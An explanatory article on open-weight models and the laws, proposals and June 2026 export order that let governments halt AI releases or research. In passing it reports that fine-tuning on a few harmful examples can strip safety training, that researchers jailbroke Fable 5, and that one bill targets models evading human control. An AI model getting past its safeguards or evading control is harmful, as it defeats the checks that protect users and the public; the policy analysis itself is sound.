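# Open-source and academic-freedom arguments against government powers to halt AI model release and research

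## Open weights, closed models and the power to halt

A halt power is legal authority to stop the training, release, continued availability or publication of an AI model, or of research on it. Several laws and bills since 2023 would give governments such powers, and in June 2026 a US export-control order led one company to switch off two models. Opponents include developers of freely downloadable models, academics, civil-liberties groups, chip and cloud companies, and venture investors. Much of the dispute arises because a company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded.

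### Weights and kinds of release

A current AI model consists mostly of numbers, called weights or parameters. Its architecture determines which arithmetic operations the computer performs with them and in what order, and training adjusts them until the outputs are useful. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to EconoTimes' *Technology Coalition Urges U.S. to Avoid Premature Open-Weight AI Limits* (2026). The weights of the top open models still fit on an ordinary hard drive; Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, puts them at around one terabyte.

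Producing a model's weights is far harder than using them. According to Barnett, a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time, may need 10,000 or 100,000 specialised chips to train but only a few to run. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Anyone who obtains the weights can use the model without spending that money.

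Developers choose how much of a model to release. With a closed model, the weights stay on the developer's servers, and customers use the model through a chat page or by sending requests from their own software. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) stresses how little these customers see of the process that turns their input into output text, which may involve several models and filters. The paper counts a model as open-weight when outsiders receive the complete weights, a description of the architecture and enough code to run the model on any input. They can then compute the probability that the model assigns to every possible next word, whereas a customer of a closed model may see only the word it picked.

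Journalists and companies often call such models "open source", but the term has a stricter meaning. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, requires that anyone may use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose. It also requires the full training code and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Most downloadable models do not meet these requirements. Meta's Llama models, for instance, have a restrictive licence and come without training code. An organisation that holds only a model's weights can train it further but, as *Project Greenhouse* (2026) points out, may be unable to rebuild it from a different mix of data or with a different training objective.

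Weights matter most for halting, though, because they are enough to run a model and change its behaviour, and licence terms do little to stop a determined user. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that Chinese military users adopted Meta's models although the licence explicitly forbade it.

### Why only hosted access can be withdrawn

Someone who uses a hosted model depends on the developer for every answer. The developer can refuse a request or close an account, and can change the safeguards or shut down the service for everyone at once. A downloaded model runs on the user's own machine without contacting the developer, and the user decides whether to install a corrected version.

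As Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a company can open a closed model whenever it likes but cannot close an open one. Their framework has some credibility on this point because one of its two sponsors, the Chinese company Z.AI, releases open-weight models. They add that a small number of harmful training examples can undo a model's safety training. A skilled team can do this once and post the altered model, and people without that skill can then download it.

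Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub, where most people find models, can take a file down. Bengio and colleagues think this significantly hinders casual misusers but only weakly hinders motivated people, who can look for a copy elsewhere.

Closed weights might still be stolen, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly documented case as of December 2025. A government also cannot easily confirm that a company has destroyed a model, because training spreads copies across many chips and saves intermediate versions. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem. The company can, however, reliably withdraw access to the model.

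### Four forms of halt power

The earliest a government can act is at the training stage, by forbidding a developer to begin or finish a training run, usually one above a set amount of computing. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian organisation that wants governments to keep the option of restraining AI, thinks this is by far the most practical stage at which to intervene. Large runs need thousands of chips, and most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large data centres. Once a dangerous model exists, a government would have to watch every small cluster able to run it.

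A block on release applies to a model that exists but is not yet public. The government may forbid releases case by case or require approval before any model is released. The block may cover all forms of access or only the publication of weights. This distinction matters to open-weight developers because a ban only on publishing weights would still let closed competitors offer access to their models.

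Suspension comes later still, when the authority orders the temporary or permanent withdrawal of a model already in use. The fourth form forbids a line of research or the publication of its results. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) list all of these as possible measures, including identifying and banning particular lines of research on training methods. They list mandatory reporting and outside evaluation separately, as ways of monitoring developers.

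A power to halt release should be kept distinct from reporting duties, voluntary testing and liability, though public argument often runs them together. A reporting duty obliges a company to tell the government what its model can do, but leaves the company free to release it. Voluntary testing constrains the company even less. A US executive order of 2 June 2026 asked agencies to design a voluntary evaluation process in which developers might give the government access up to 30 days before other trusted partners. According to EconoTimes, the order disclaimed any authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance. Under liability rules, a company that releases a harmful model may have to pay damages afterwards, and may hold a model back for fear of them, but it still makes the decision. A developer can also delay its own release without any halt power being involved, as Z.AI did when it let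 vetted security partners test its GLM-5.3 model before it published the weights.

The distinction between a power to halt a release and weaker forms of oversight is not always clear. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) analysed a proposal that would require models to be evaluated before release by CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre. CAISI could not veto a release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline, so the government could impose a short delay but not a ban. Informal pressure can also blur the distinction. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reports that OpenAI had to delay the full rollout of its GPT-5.6 model after US officials became concerned about its capabilities, only weeks after an executive order based on voluntary cooperation.

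### What an order could achieve in three cases

A government can quickly suspend a closed model that customers reach through the developer's servers. When the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, the company disabled both for everyone the same day, according to Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*. Nolan reports that it restored access some weeks later. The government could reverse its decision because the weights had stayed with the developer. For the same reason, if an order only ends customers' access, the developer may still use the model internally, unless the order forbids that too and someone can check.

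Suppose a developer has posted a model's weights and people have copied them ten thousand times. An order can still make the developer stop distributing the model, make hosting sites under the country's jurisdiction delete it, and forbid domestic companies to build products on it. But it cannot recall the copies people have already downloaded. If the authorities found and erased 99.9 per cent of them, ten would remain, and any one of those could be copied and shared again. The people most likely to obey are also not the ones such an order is usually meant to stop. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made this point in the company's July 2026 statement on open weights, arguing that a ban on use by US businesses would do nothing about criminals. An order might even do some harm if it closed the developer's page and cut careful users off from corrected versions.

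The largest open-weight models are somewhat easier to control because, as Tse and colleagues note, they take substantial computing and expertise to run and modify, which puts them beyond most individuals. A government could therefore put pressure on the cloud companies that rent out the hardware. Barnett is more pessimistic, expecting that a dangerous model would very likely run on a cluster too small for anyone to monitor. The two views are compatible, since a machine that is too expensive for a hobbyist may be a modest purchase for a company, a well-funded criminal group or a foreign ministry. The order would therefore stop some users but not all.

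In the third case, a university group has written a paper on how to train one large model across many small, distant clusters. There is no training run or release to halt, so only the fourth form of halt power applies. Supporters have a reason to want that power, because a limit on large training runs assumes that dangerous models need large, visible clusters, and a method like this one weakens that assumption. So does any method that reduces the computing needed for training. Barnett cites estimates that the computing needed for a given level of capability falls between threefold and sixtyfold a year. At those rates, a run that takes 30,000 chips today would take between 500 and 10,000 a year later.

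An order issued before publication could delay the paper, but its authors would still know the idea, and another group could find it, since companies and small teams both publish on the subject. An order issued after publication could achieve very little, because readers who understand a method can reproduce it without a file. They would still need chips, data and money to build a working model, however, and a government can continue to control the chips. Enforcement would also be intrusive. Barnett suggests tracking researchers and interviewing them regularly about their work, and concedes that the scheme weakens if they move to countries that will not cooperate. In the United States, an order to withhold a paper would also count as a prior restraint, a legal bar on speech before publication, which courts presume unconstitutional.

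A halt power is strongest over training and hosted models, much weaker over weights already in circulation, and weakest over published ideas. Critics conclude from this that orders against open models and research burden law-abiding people while providing little protection. Supporters conclude that governments must act early or lose the chance.

### The five claims against halt powers

The critics' case consists of five claims, which do not depend on one another:

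1. Halt powers discourage publication, because researchers and developers who fear an order will hold back work that no order would have touched.
2. They concentrate capability in a few closed companies, which can afford to deal with regulators and which lose competitors when open models disappear.
3. They weaken independent safety research, the study of a model's risks by people who do not answer to its developer, because much of that work needs the weights.
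4. They delay defenders more than attackers, since a hospital or a software maintainer obeys the law and a criminal does not.
5. They move development abroad, to places where the order does not apply.

Academics and civil-liberties groups make the first claim most forcefully. The other four appear, in some form, in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter of 24 July that more than 270 organisations had signed by early August. The letter opposes prohibitions and premature restrictions on open weights, but does not discuss whether a government should be able to suspend a hosted model. It also acknowledges that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace.

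Many signatories have money at stake. Nvidia and AMD sell chips that run downloaded models, Microsoft, Amazon and CoreWeave rent out computing power, and Andreessen Horowitz and General Catalyst invest in technology companies, which can build on free weights without paying to train their own models. Meta and Mistral publish open-weight models themselves. Google and OpenAI also signed, even though their leading models are closed.

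Anthropic did not sign, but it also has a commercial interest. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) describes accusations that the company wants to shield its closed-model business from competition. Amodei denies this. He calls open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and asks for mandatory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. *Anthropic Calls U.S. Order to Suspend Access to Fable 5* (2026) reports that, after the June order, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process.

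Supporters of halt powers differ about how much to stop, and few want to stop everything now. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement in July 2026 asking the US government to support international work on tools for slowing AI development, if that becomes necessary. Nolan quotes a policy specialist who had spoken to many signers and said they did not want a pause. Barnett similarly argues that governments should prepare while they still can, because nobody can say in advance which model or advance will make restraint impossible. This is a reason to have the power to halt, but it doesn't settle how often to use it.

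Supporters reply that openness does not always favour safety. In biology, Amodei expects the opposite of what the letter describes in cybersecurity, because a capable model might help someone make a pandemic virus quickly from widely available materials, while a defence takes years to deliver. Critics answer that regulators should look at marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond what existing models and tools already make possible. For many releases, this risk is small. But Bengio and colleagues warn that small increases accumulate. If each of ten releases raised the risk by 5 per cent over the one before, the total risk would rise by 63 per cent, and a regulator judging each release separately might have approved them all.

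## Laws and proposals that would let a government halt a model or a line of research

American laws written for frontier AI require developers to publish and report information, but give no official the power to stop a release. The June 2026 order relied on export-control law, which Congress wrote for other purposes. The European Union has gone further. The broadest powers to halt models or research appear in proposals that no legislature has adopted, beginning with two from early 2024.

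### The licensing proposals of 2024

In February 2024 Gladstone AI, a four-person company that gave AI briefings to government staff, delivered an action plan that the US State Department had commissioned but did not adopt as policy. Gladstone wanted Congress to make it illegal to train a model with more computing power than a limit set by a new agency. As an example, it suggested a limit just above what OpenAI and Google had used for GPT-4 and Gemini. Frontier developers would still need permission to train and deploy models below the limit. Gladstone also urged the authorities to consider outlawing the publication of powerful models' weights, with prison as a possible penalty. Because the limit depended on the size of the training run, the agency would not have to show that a particular model was dangerous. Gladstone had some commercial interest in this advice, since it also recommended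 spending more on teaching officials about AI.

In April 2024 the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, published *Model Legislation*, a complete bill for Congress called the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who supports most of its core ideas, reviewed it clause by clause in *RTFB*. The act initially sorts models by the number of arithmetic operations used in training. Below 10²⁴ operations, a developer has no duties. Above that, it must register its training plan, test the model every month and stop training if the model scores 80 per cent on any of a set of benchmarks.

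Models at or near the frontier, or with a capability that could pose major security risks, would need separate permits for the hardware, the training, possession of the weights and deployment. Panels of three randomly chosen judges would decide applications within 60 days. A developer who lost could appeal to a board and then to the courts. The judges would score each application, counting the applicant's reputation as well as its safety plan. Mowshowitz worried that officials could use the scoring to shut out newcomers or people they disliked.

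The emergency-powers section would let the President declare an emergency for up to a year over a national-security risk from AI, and only Congress could extend it. During the emergency, the government could suspend permits, stop frontier AI work, seize weights, restrict access to hardware or impose a general moratorium. It could also take "any other actions consistent with this statutory scheme" that the agency's head thought necessary to avert a serious and immediate threat. Ignoring an emergency order one was able to obey would be a felony punishable by 10 to 25 years in prison.

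Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, called this "the most authoritarian piece of tech legislation" of his policy career. He objected most to the section on rulemaking, which would let the agency bring an urgent rule into force without the usual wait for congressional review. If Congress struck a rule down, the agency could reissue it after changing one threshold or penalty by 20 per cent. A court could weaken a rule that made the definitions stricter only if there was clear and convincing evidence that weakening it was safe or that the agency had exceeded its authority. Even Mowshowitz agreed with Chilson about the 20 per cent clause and wanted it removed.

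Chilson took the attack to the libertarian magazine *Reason* that summer. The Center's director replied on three points, as Green-Lowe (2024), in *Letter to the Editor of Reason Magazine*, set them out:

- **Harmless models.** Chilson had written that the act would regulate systems such as weather forecasting. Green-Lowe answered that it explicitly exempts them. Mowshowitz describes something weaker, a fast-track form of less than two pages, which is still an application.
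- **Open-source projects.** To the charge that they would have to track their users, Green-Lowe replied that they would pay no application fees and that regulators would have to apply the safety rules fairly to them. Neither point answers the charge.
- **Emergency powers.** Chilson gave their length as six months, and Green-Lowe said they would lapse after two unless the President approved them. This is compatible with the one-year limit in Mowshowitz's account if the two months apply to the agency acting alone.

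Under the act, the judges would score a deployment on whether the developer could trace the model, keep it out of countries without adequate safety laws, prevent dangerous modifications and shut it down. A developer who publishes weights can do none of these things. The act forbids automatic refusals and requires officials to weigh the benefits of open development against the difficulty of withdrawing an open model. Mowshowitz, who supports the act and thinks open models should be illegal once they are dangerous enough, could not see how one would ever pass. Critics who argue that open models could not pass can therefore cite one of the act's supporters. Research projects would be exempt from fees, but if they needed a permit to hold the weights, that would be a bigger obstacle than the fees.

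### California's SB 1047 and the copies held by others

Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, introduced in California in February 2024, set rules for large AI models without requiring permits. It applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and, in later versions, at a cost of more than $100 million. Before training such a model, a developer had to write a safety plan and be able to carry out a "full shutdown". The developer could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. The state's attorney general could sue, and a judge could then order the developer to stop. The court would decide how long the order lasted, and the developer could appeal as in any civil case.

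The first version of the bill defined a full shutdown to include all copies of the model and everything derived from it. Open-source developers objected that a developer cannot shut down a copy on someone else's computer, so the requirement amounted to a ban on publishing weights. Their objection was sound, and by June Wiener had amended the definition to cover only training and the models and derivatives that the developer controlled.

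In August the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li still argued in *Fortune* that the bill's "kill switch" would make programmers afraid to build on models that might be deleted. Under the amended definition, a developer had no duty to delete anyone else's copy. Li also had a stake in the bill because her start-up, World Labs, had taken money from Andreessen Horowitz, one of its main opponents.

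The amendments left another problem for developers of open models. The ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm also took account of what others might do with modified copies. Since others can undo a model's safety training, a developer who wanted to publish the weights would have to show that the model was safe enough without it. A developer of a closed model could rely on filters and account bans. The bill thus treated the two forms of release differently without mentioning open source, and whether one sees this as a flaw or as the purpose depends on how likely one thinks such harm is.

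The bill posed less risk to university researchers. No university was spending $100 million to train a model, and under the August amendments someone who spent less than $10 million modifying a downloaded model did not become its developer. The amendments also dropped a planned state agency for frontier models and changed the developer's duty to reasonable care. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, mainly because it singled out the largest and most expensive models. He thought smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous, and that the bill could give the public a false sense of security.

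### The European power to restrict or recall

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act allows the European Commission to request that a provider restrict the availability of a general-purpose model, withdraw it or recall it. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so the request is effectively binding. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since August 2026.

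The Act is less exact about the evidence the Commission needs. Before it asks for measures to reduce a risk, the Commission must have evaluated the model and found "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, meaning one large enough to affect the Union as a whole. Article 93 does not repeat this condition for a restriction or recall, which need only be necessary and appropriate, and it sets no time limit on either. The provider has some protection, since the Commission's AI Office may first open a dialogue, the provider can offer binding commitments instead, and the EU courts can review the decision.

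The Act exempts providers of open-weight models from some paperwork if they publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model under a free licence. The exemption does not cover models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. The same recall power applies to open-weight models with systemic risk as to closed ones, though a recall could not reach existing copies.

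The Act has broad exclusions for models developed and used solely for scientific research and development, and for research and testing before a model reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. A university that trains a model and studies it in its own laboratory is clearly outside the Act. Its status is less clear if it posts the weights for anyone to use, because research is then no longer the only purpose. The university could still argue that the Act's market rules apply to supply in the course of a commercial activity, which a free academic release may not be.

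### State laws that require disclosure

OpenAI favoured licences for powerful models in 2023, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, but state legislatures have since chosen lighter rules. Laws passed in California, New York and Illinois focus on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

California's SB 53, which Newsom signed a year after vetoing SB 1047, requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to publish a report when they release one and to notify the state of serious safety incidents. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. SB 53 does not let any official block a model, though a large company would break the law if it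 released a dangerous model that its own framework had promised to hold back. The duties are the same for open and closed models, except those on securing unpublished weights.

New York came closer to giving the state power to halt a model. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, barred large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction, or for penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The bill exempted academic research by accredited universities. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December only after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to SB 53. The amendments removed the ban on deployment and cut the maximum penalties to $1 million and $3 million. The objection that the RAISE Act would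 block releases therefore applies to the June version.

### Proposals to restrict research itself

These texts all regulate models, but the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Barnett works, would also restrict research. In November 2025 its governance team published a draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, for a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would forbid training runs above 10²⁴ operations and monitor those between 10²² and 10²⁴. The Center for AI Policy had used 10²⁴ as its threshold for monitoring. By outside estimates, training GPT-4 took about twenty times that many operations.

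The treaty would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the treaty harder to verify. For example, it would ban a paper on training a large model across many small clusters, because inspectors would be looking for large ones. The authorities would not need evidence that a particular project was dangerous, because the ban would cover the whole subject. The ban would last until AI development could go ahead without the risks the treaty is meant to prevent, which might take decades or never happen.

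The draft would prohibit research into more efficient training methods because they weaken any limit on computing. For the same reason, it is hard to exempt universities, which produce many of these methods. The prohibition's scope is also hard to define, because a better way of training language models is useful to people working on translation or protein structures too. No government has adopted the draft.

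### The federal bills in December 2026

Congress has not passed any of the bills that would let the federal government halt a model or a line of research. In 2025 senators proposed the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers of the largest models to take part in tests at the Department of Energy. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, a developer that did not comply could not deploy its model, and deployment explicitly includes open-source release. The penalty would be at least $1 million a day. A developer that did comply could deploy its model even if the tests went badly, although, according to the text on congress.wiki, the department would also recommend future licensing requirements.

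In July 2026 Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order the slowdown or shutdown of a system that can cause catastrophic harm, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch for AI*, 2026). The bill would generally cover systems that took more than $100 million of computing to develop and companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*). Defying an emergency order could cost a company $20 million a day. Companies would have to be able to stop a model's operation and cut off its users. A company that publishes its weights can do neither for copies that others hold, which revives the dispute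 over SB 1047. Wiener's solution, to limit the duty to copies the developer controls, would work here as well.

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced on 23 July, sets out a more careful procedure. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its referral to two House committees. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict the development, deployment or internal use of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The Secretary would have to find in writing that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, meaning a present or impending danger of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The incident would have to involve help with weapons, serious harmful conduct without human oversight, or a model evading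 control.

The Secretary could issue a provisional order before that finding, based on a preliminary determination, but it would expire after 45 days. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only on a fresh finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in the federal courts in Washington. No federal official could restrict a frontier model on these grounds in any other way. This would protect developers from improvised emergency orders, though perhaps not from orders on other grounds, such as export control.

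The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill, covers open weights by defining "deploy" to include making a model available for others to copy and modify. If a developer has already offered a model through its servers, releasing the weights may count as a substantial modification and require a new public report. The developer can publish the report on the same day as the weights, and nobody has to approve it. A company could therefore publish any weights it liked unless an emergency order stopped it.

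It is less certain how the bill would handle marginal risk. It counts help with a weapon only if the help is "not publicly available", so a developer might argue that its model adds nothing to what people can already download. But a separate exclusion for public information applies only if the information is available from a source other than a foundation model, the bill's term for a broadly trained general-purpose model. A developer could not use this exclusion by pointing to a rival's open weights. The difference would matter in a dispute because critics of halt orders usually compare a new model with those already in circulation.

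The bill's definitions contain no exemption for universities. Few universities could afford a training run of 10²⁶ operations, the bill's threshold, but the total includes both original training and later fine-tuning. On a literal reading, a university group that fine-tuned a downloaded frontier model might have to add the original developer's computing to its own. It would then have to file incident reports with the government and could receive an emergency order. Congress probably does not intend this and could rule it out by adding a sentence to the bill. Supporters of halt powers object that the Commerce Department could raise the threshold but not lower it, even if dangerous models came to need less computing.

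Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte's formal support. The original would have stopped states from adding their own requirements on catastrophic risk, audits and incident reports. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), the revised version would leave stronger state laws in place and contains no binding federal safety standards.

In the Senate, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a bill that would let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe. A company could challenge the decision in federal court. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, takes these terms from a September Reuters report. At that point the senators had published no text and had not agreed how much power the government should have. Their draft would also override state AI laws. Anthropic has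 circulated a separate draft, which leaked in October. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, found Anthropic's draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it would arguably make dangerous releases harder to stop than they are now. Hashim suspected that the company's business interests had prevailed.

Two stronger bills followed in early December. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of any advanced model. Independent organisations would examine the models. Hashim and colleagues, who welcome both bills, think the act would in effect put the Trump administration's current practice into law. If "release" is as broad in this bill as "deploy" is in the FRONTIER Act, a developer would need approval to publish weights.

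The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used them, even internally. Models would have to meet federal standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The Secretary would also have an emergency power that took effect almost immediately, while most other measures would take effect after 18 months. Jacobs describes this power as "targeted" and meant for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026).

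This draft also covers research inside companies. CAISI, the government's testing centre, could require a developer to limit how fast its models gain capabilities or the resources it puts into developing them. It could also require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues read as a power to ban fully automated AI research. These powers apply to how a frontier company runs its own development, so they would not obviously affect a professor's paper on the same subject.

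### Which activities the texts put at risk

These laws and proposals most threaten the publication of a frontier model's weights. Gladstone's plan might have made it a crime, and the Center for AI Policy's act would have required permits that an open-weight developer could hardly obtain. The draft treaty would prevent anyone from training a new frontier model. Among the bills still under discussion, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act pose the greatest threat to open-weight developers, because either could let the government refuse a release without an emergency, which the FRONTIER Act would require. The EU can already order a provider to withdraw a model. SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act grant none of these powers, so critics who object to them have to argue from the burden of reporting or from what legislators might do next.

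Academic study of models that are already public is much safer from these powers than the release of new ones. The EU excludes pure research from its rules, and the American thresholds are far above what a university can spend on training, although the FRONTIER Act's rule on fine-tuning needs to be fixed. Researchers could still lose the supply of new models to study if developers cannot publish the weights or decide not to risk it.

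Only the draft treaty would prohibit research papers because of their subject. The Center for AI Policy's moratorium might have had a similar effect during an emergency, because it allowed the government to stop work on frontier AI in general. None of the bills before Congress in December 2026 contains a comparable ban on publishing research.

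## The June 2026 order that took two models offline

On 12 June 2026 Anthropic switched off two of its newest models worldwide after receiving a letter from the US Commerce Department. This is the clearest use of a halt power so far. The letter relied on export-control law and came ten days after President Trump signed an executive order asking AI companies to cooperate voluntarily.

### The voluntary scheme and the launch

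Executive Order 14409, signed on 2 June, gave several agencies 60 days to design classified tests of AI models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency would use the results to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". A developer could give officials a preview of up to 30 days, ask whether its model qualified, and help the government choose the trusted partners who would receive it next. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a May draft had allowed 90 days for the preview, and some industry officials had pushed for 14.

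*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) limits its disclaimer of mandatory licensing to this part of the order, and officials keep any powers they hold under other laws. The Commerce Department used one of those powers on 12 June, before the voluntary scheme existed.

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with different safeguards, on 9 June. In April it had given an earlier version, Mythos Preview, to a limited group of organisations because it thought the model was too good at finding software flaws for general release. Fable 5 was the public version. Its classifiers, which are smaller AI systems, checked for requests about hacking or dangerous biology and passed them to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme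 for companies that defend important software. About 200 firms had access to Mythos through the programme in early June, according to *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026).

Within two days of the launch, researchers at Amazon found a jailbreak, a way past a model's safeguards, for Fable 5, and Amazon told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding during a call with White House officials about another subject, and they sent him to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Fortune (2026) attributes this account to two people familiar with Amazon, who added that Jassy told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, not only Anthropic's. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, so it stood to lose money if Anthropic suffered.

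### How a rule about foreigners shut out everyone

In a letter that arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic that, until further notice, it needed a licence to export either model to any country or to provide it to "any 'foreign person' wherever located". Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restriction was necessary, according to *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by News Times.

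Export law lets the Commerce Department require a licence before a company sends sensitive goods, software or technology abroad. The department usually publishes a rule that applies to everyone who sells the item. It can act faster by sending one company a private "is informed" letter, which immediately requires a licence for named items. The department had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the letter to Anthropic and had not needed to.

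Lutnick cited two legal provisions. One allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The other allows the Commerce Department to require a licence when an item might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Mayer Brown, a law firm that advises companies on export rules, calls it unprecedented to use these grounds against every foreign person, whatever their country or purpose.

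The requirement also applied inside the United States because of the deemed-export rule, which treats giving a foreign national access to controlled technology on American soil as an export to that person's home country. The rule does not apply to American citizens or permanent residents, but the requirement covered a French student using Fable 5 in Boston and an Anthropic engineer in California on a work visa.

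Anthropic therefore could not comply by blocking connections from abroad. It would have had to check each user's nationality, and it had no reliable way to do so in real time. Many requests also came from other companies' software. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) warned that a company might break the rule if its foreign staff used a tool that called one of the models in the background. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) reports that Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone that evening and left its older ones running.

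The letter did not bar Anthropic from serving Americans, and with more time the company might have built a system to check users' citizenship. But the department could expect a company facing criminal penalties to choose the safest way to comply.

### Whether using a model is an export

The legal theory depends on treating an answer from a hosted model as a transfer of technology. But in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the Commerce Department had said that a customer who uses cloud software without receiving its code has not received an export. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which would probably have been unnecessary if the department already had that power.

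Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* also compares Fable with ordinary software. The deemed-export rule covers source code, which programmers write and can read, but not the machine-readable version that a computer runs, even though an engineer can, with enough effort, work out much of the source code from that version. The government could reply that access to Fable gives away some of the technology because foreign companies can train their own models on its answers, a method called distillation. But if the possibility of reverse engineering does not make ordinary software a deemed export, it is hard to see why the possibility of distillation should do so for a model.

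In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) found the order's legal basis at least plausible. Export law defines technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and some of a model's answers might qualify, such as those that help someone build tools for a cyberattack. But this would justify controls only on dangerous answers. To justify a ban on all foreign use, the government would also have to show that Anthropic's filters could not stop those answers, which the two sides disputed.

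Rozenshtein considers weights the clearest case for export controls, because they are the technology itself. The legal objections to the June order would therefore give less protection to a developer sending weights abroad. But the export regulations have an exception for widely disseminated software, which might protect weights that are already public.

No court ruled on the order. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June, arguing that the department had exceeded its powers. It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The dismissal leaves the department free to use the same legal theory again. Spencer Fane represented Legion, so the firm's criticisms of the order are weaker independent evidence.

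### The dispute over the danger

David Sacks, a former government AI adviser who still co-chaired a presidential advisory council, gave the fullest public account of the government's reasons. He wrote the day after the shutdown that officials had warned Anthropic about the jailbreak and that Amodei had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*. In Sacks's view, the jailbreak made Fable 5 usable as a cyber weapon, and the order was a last resort.

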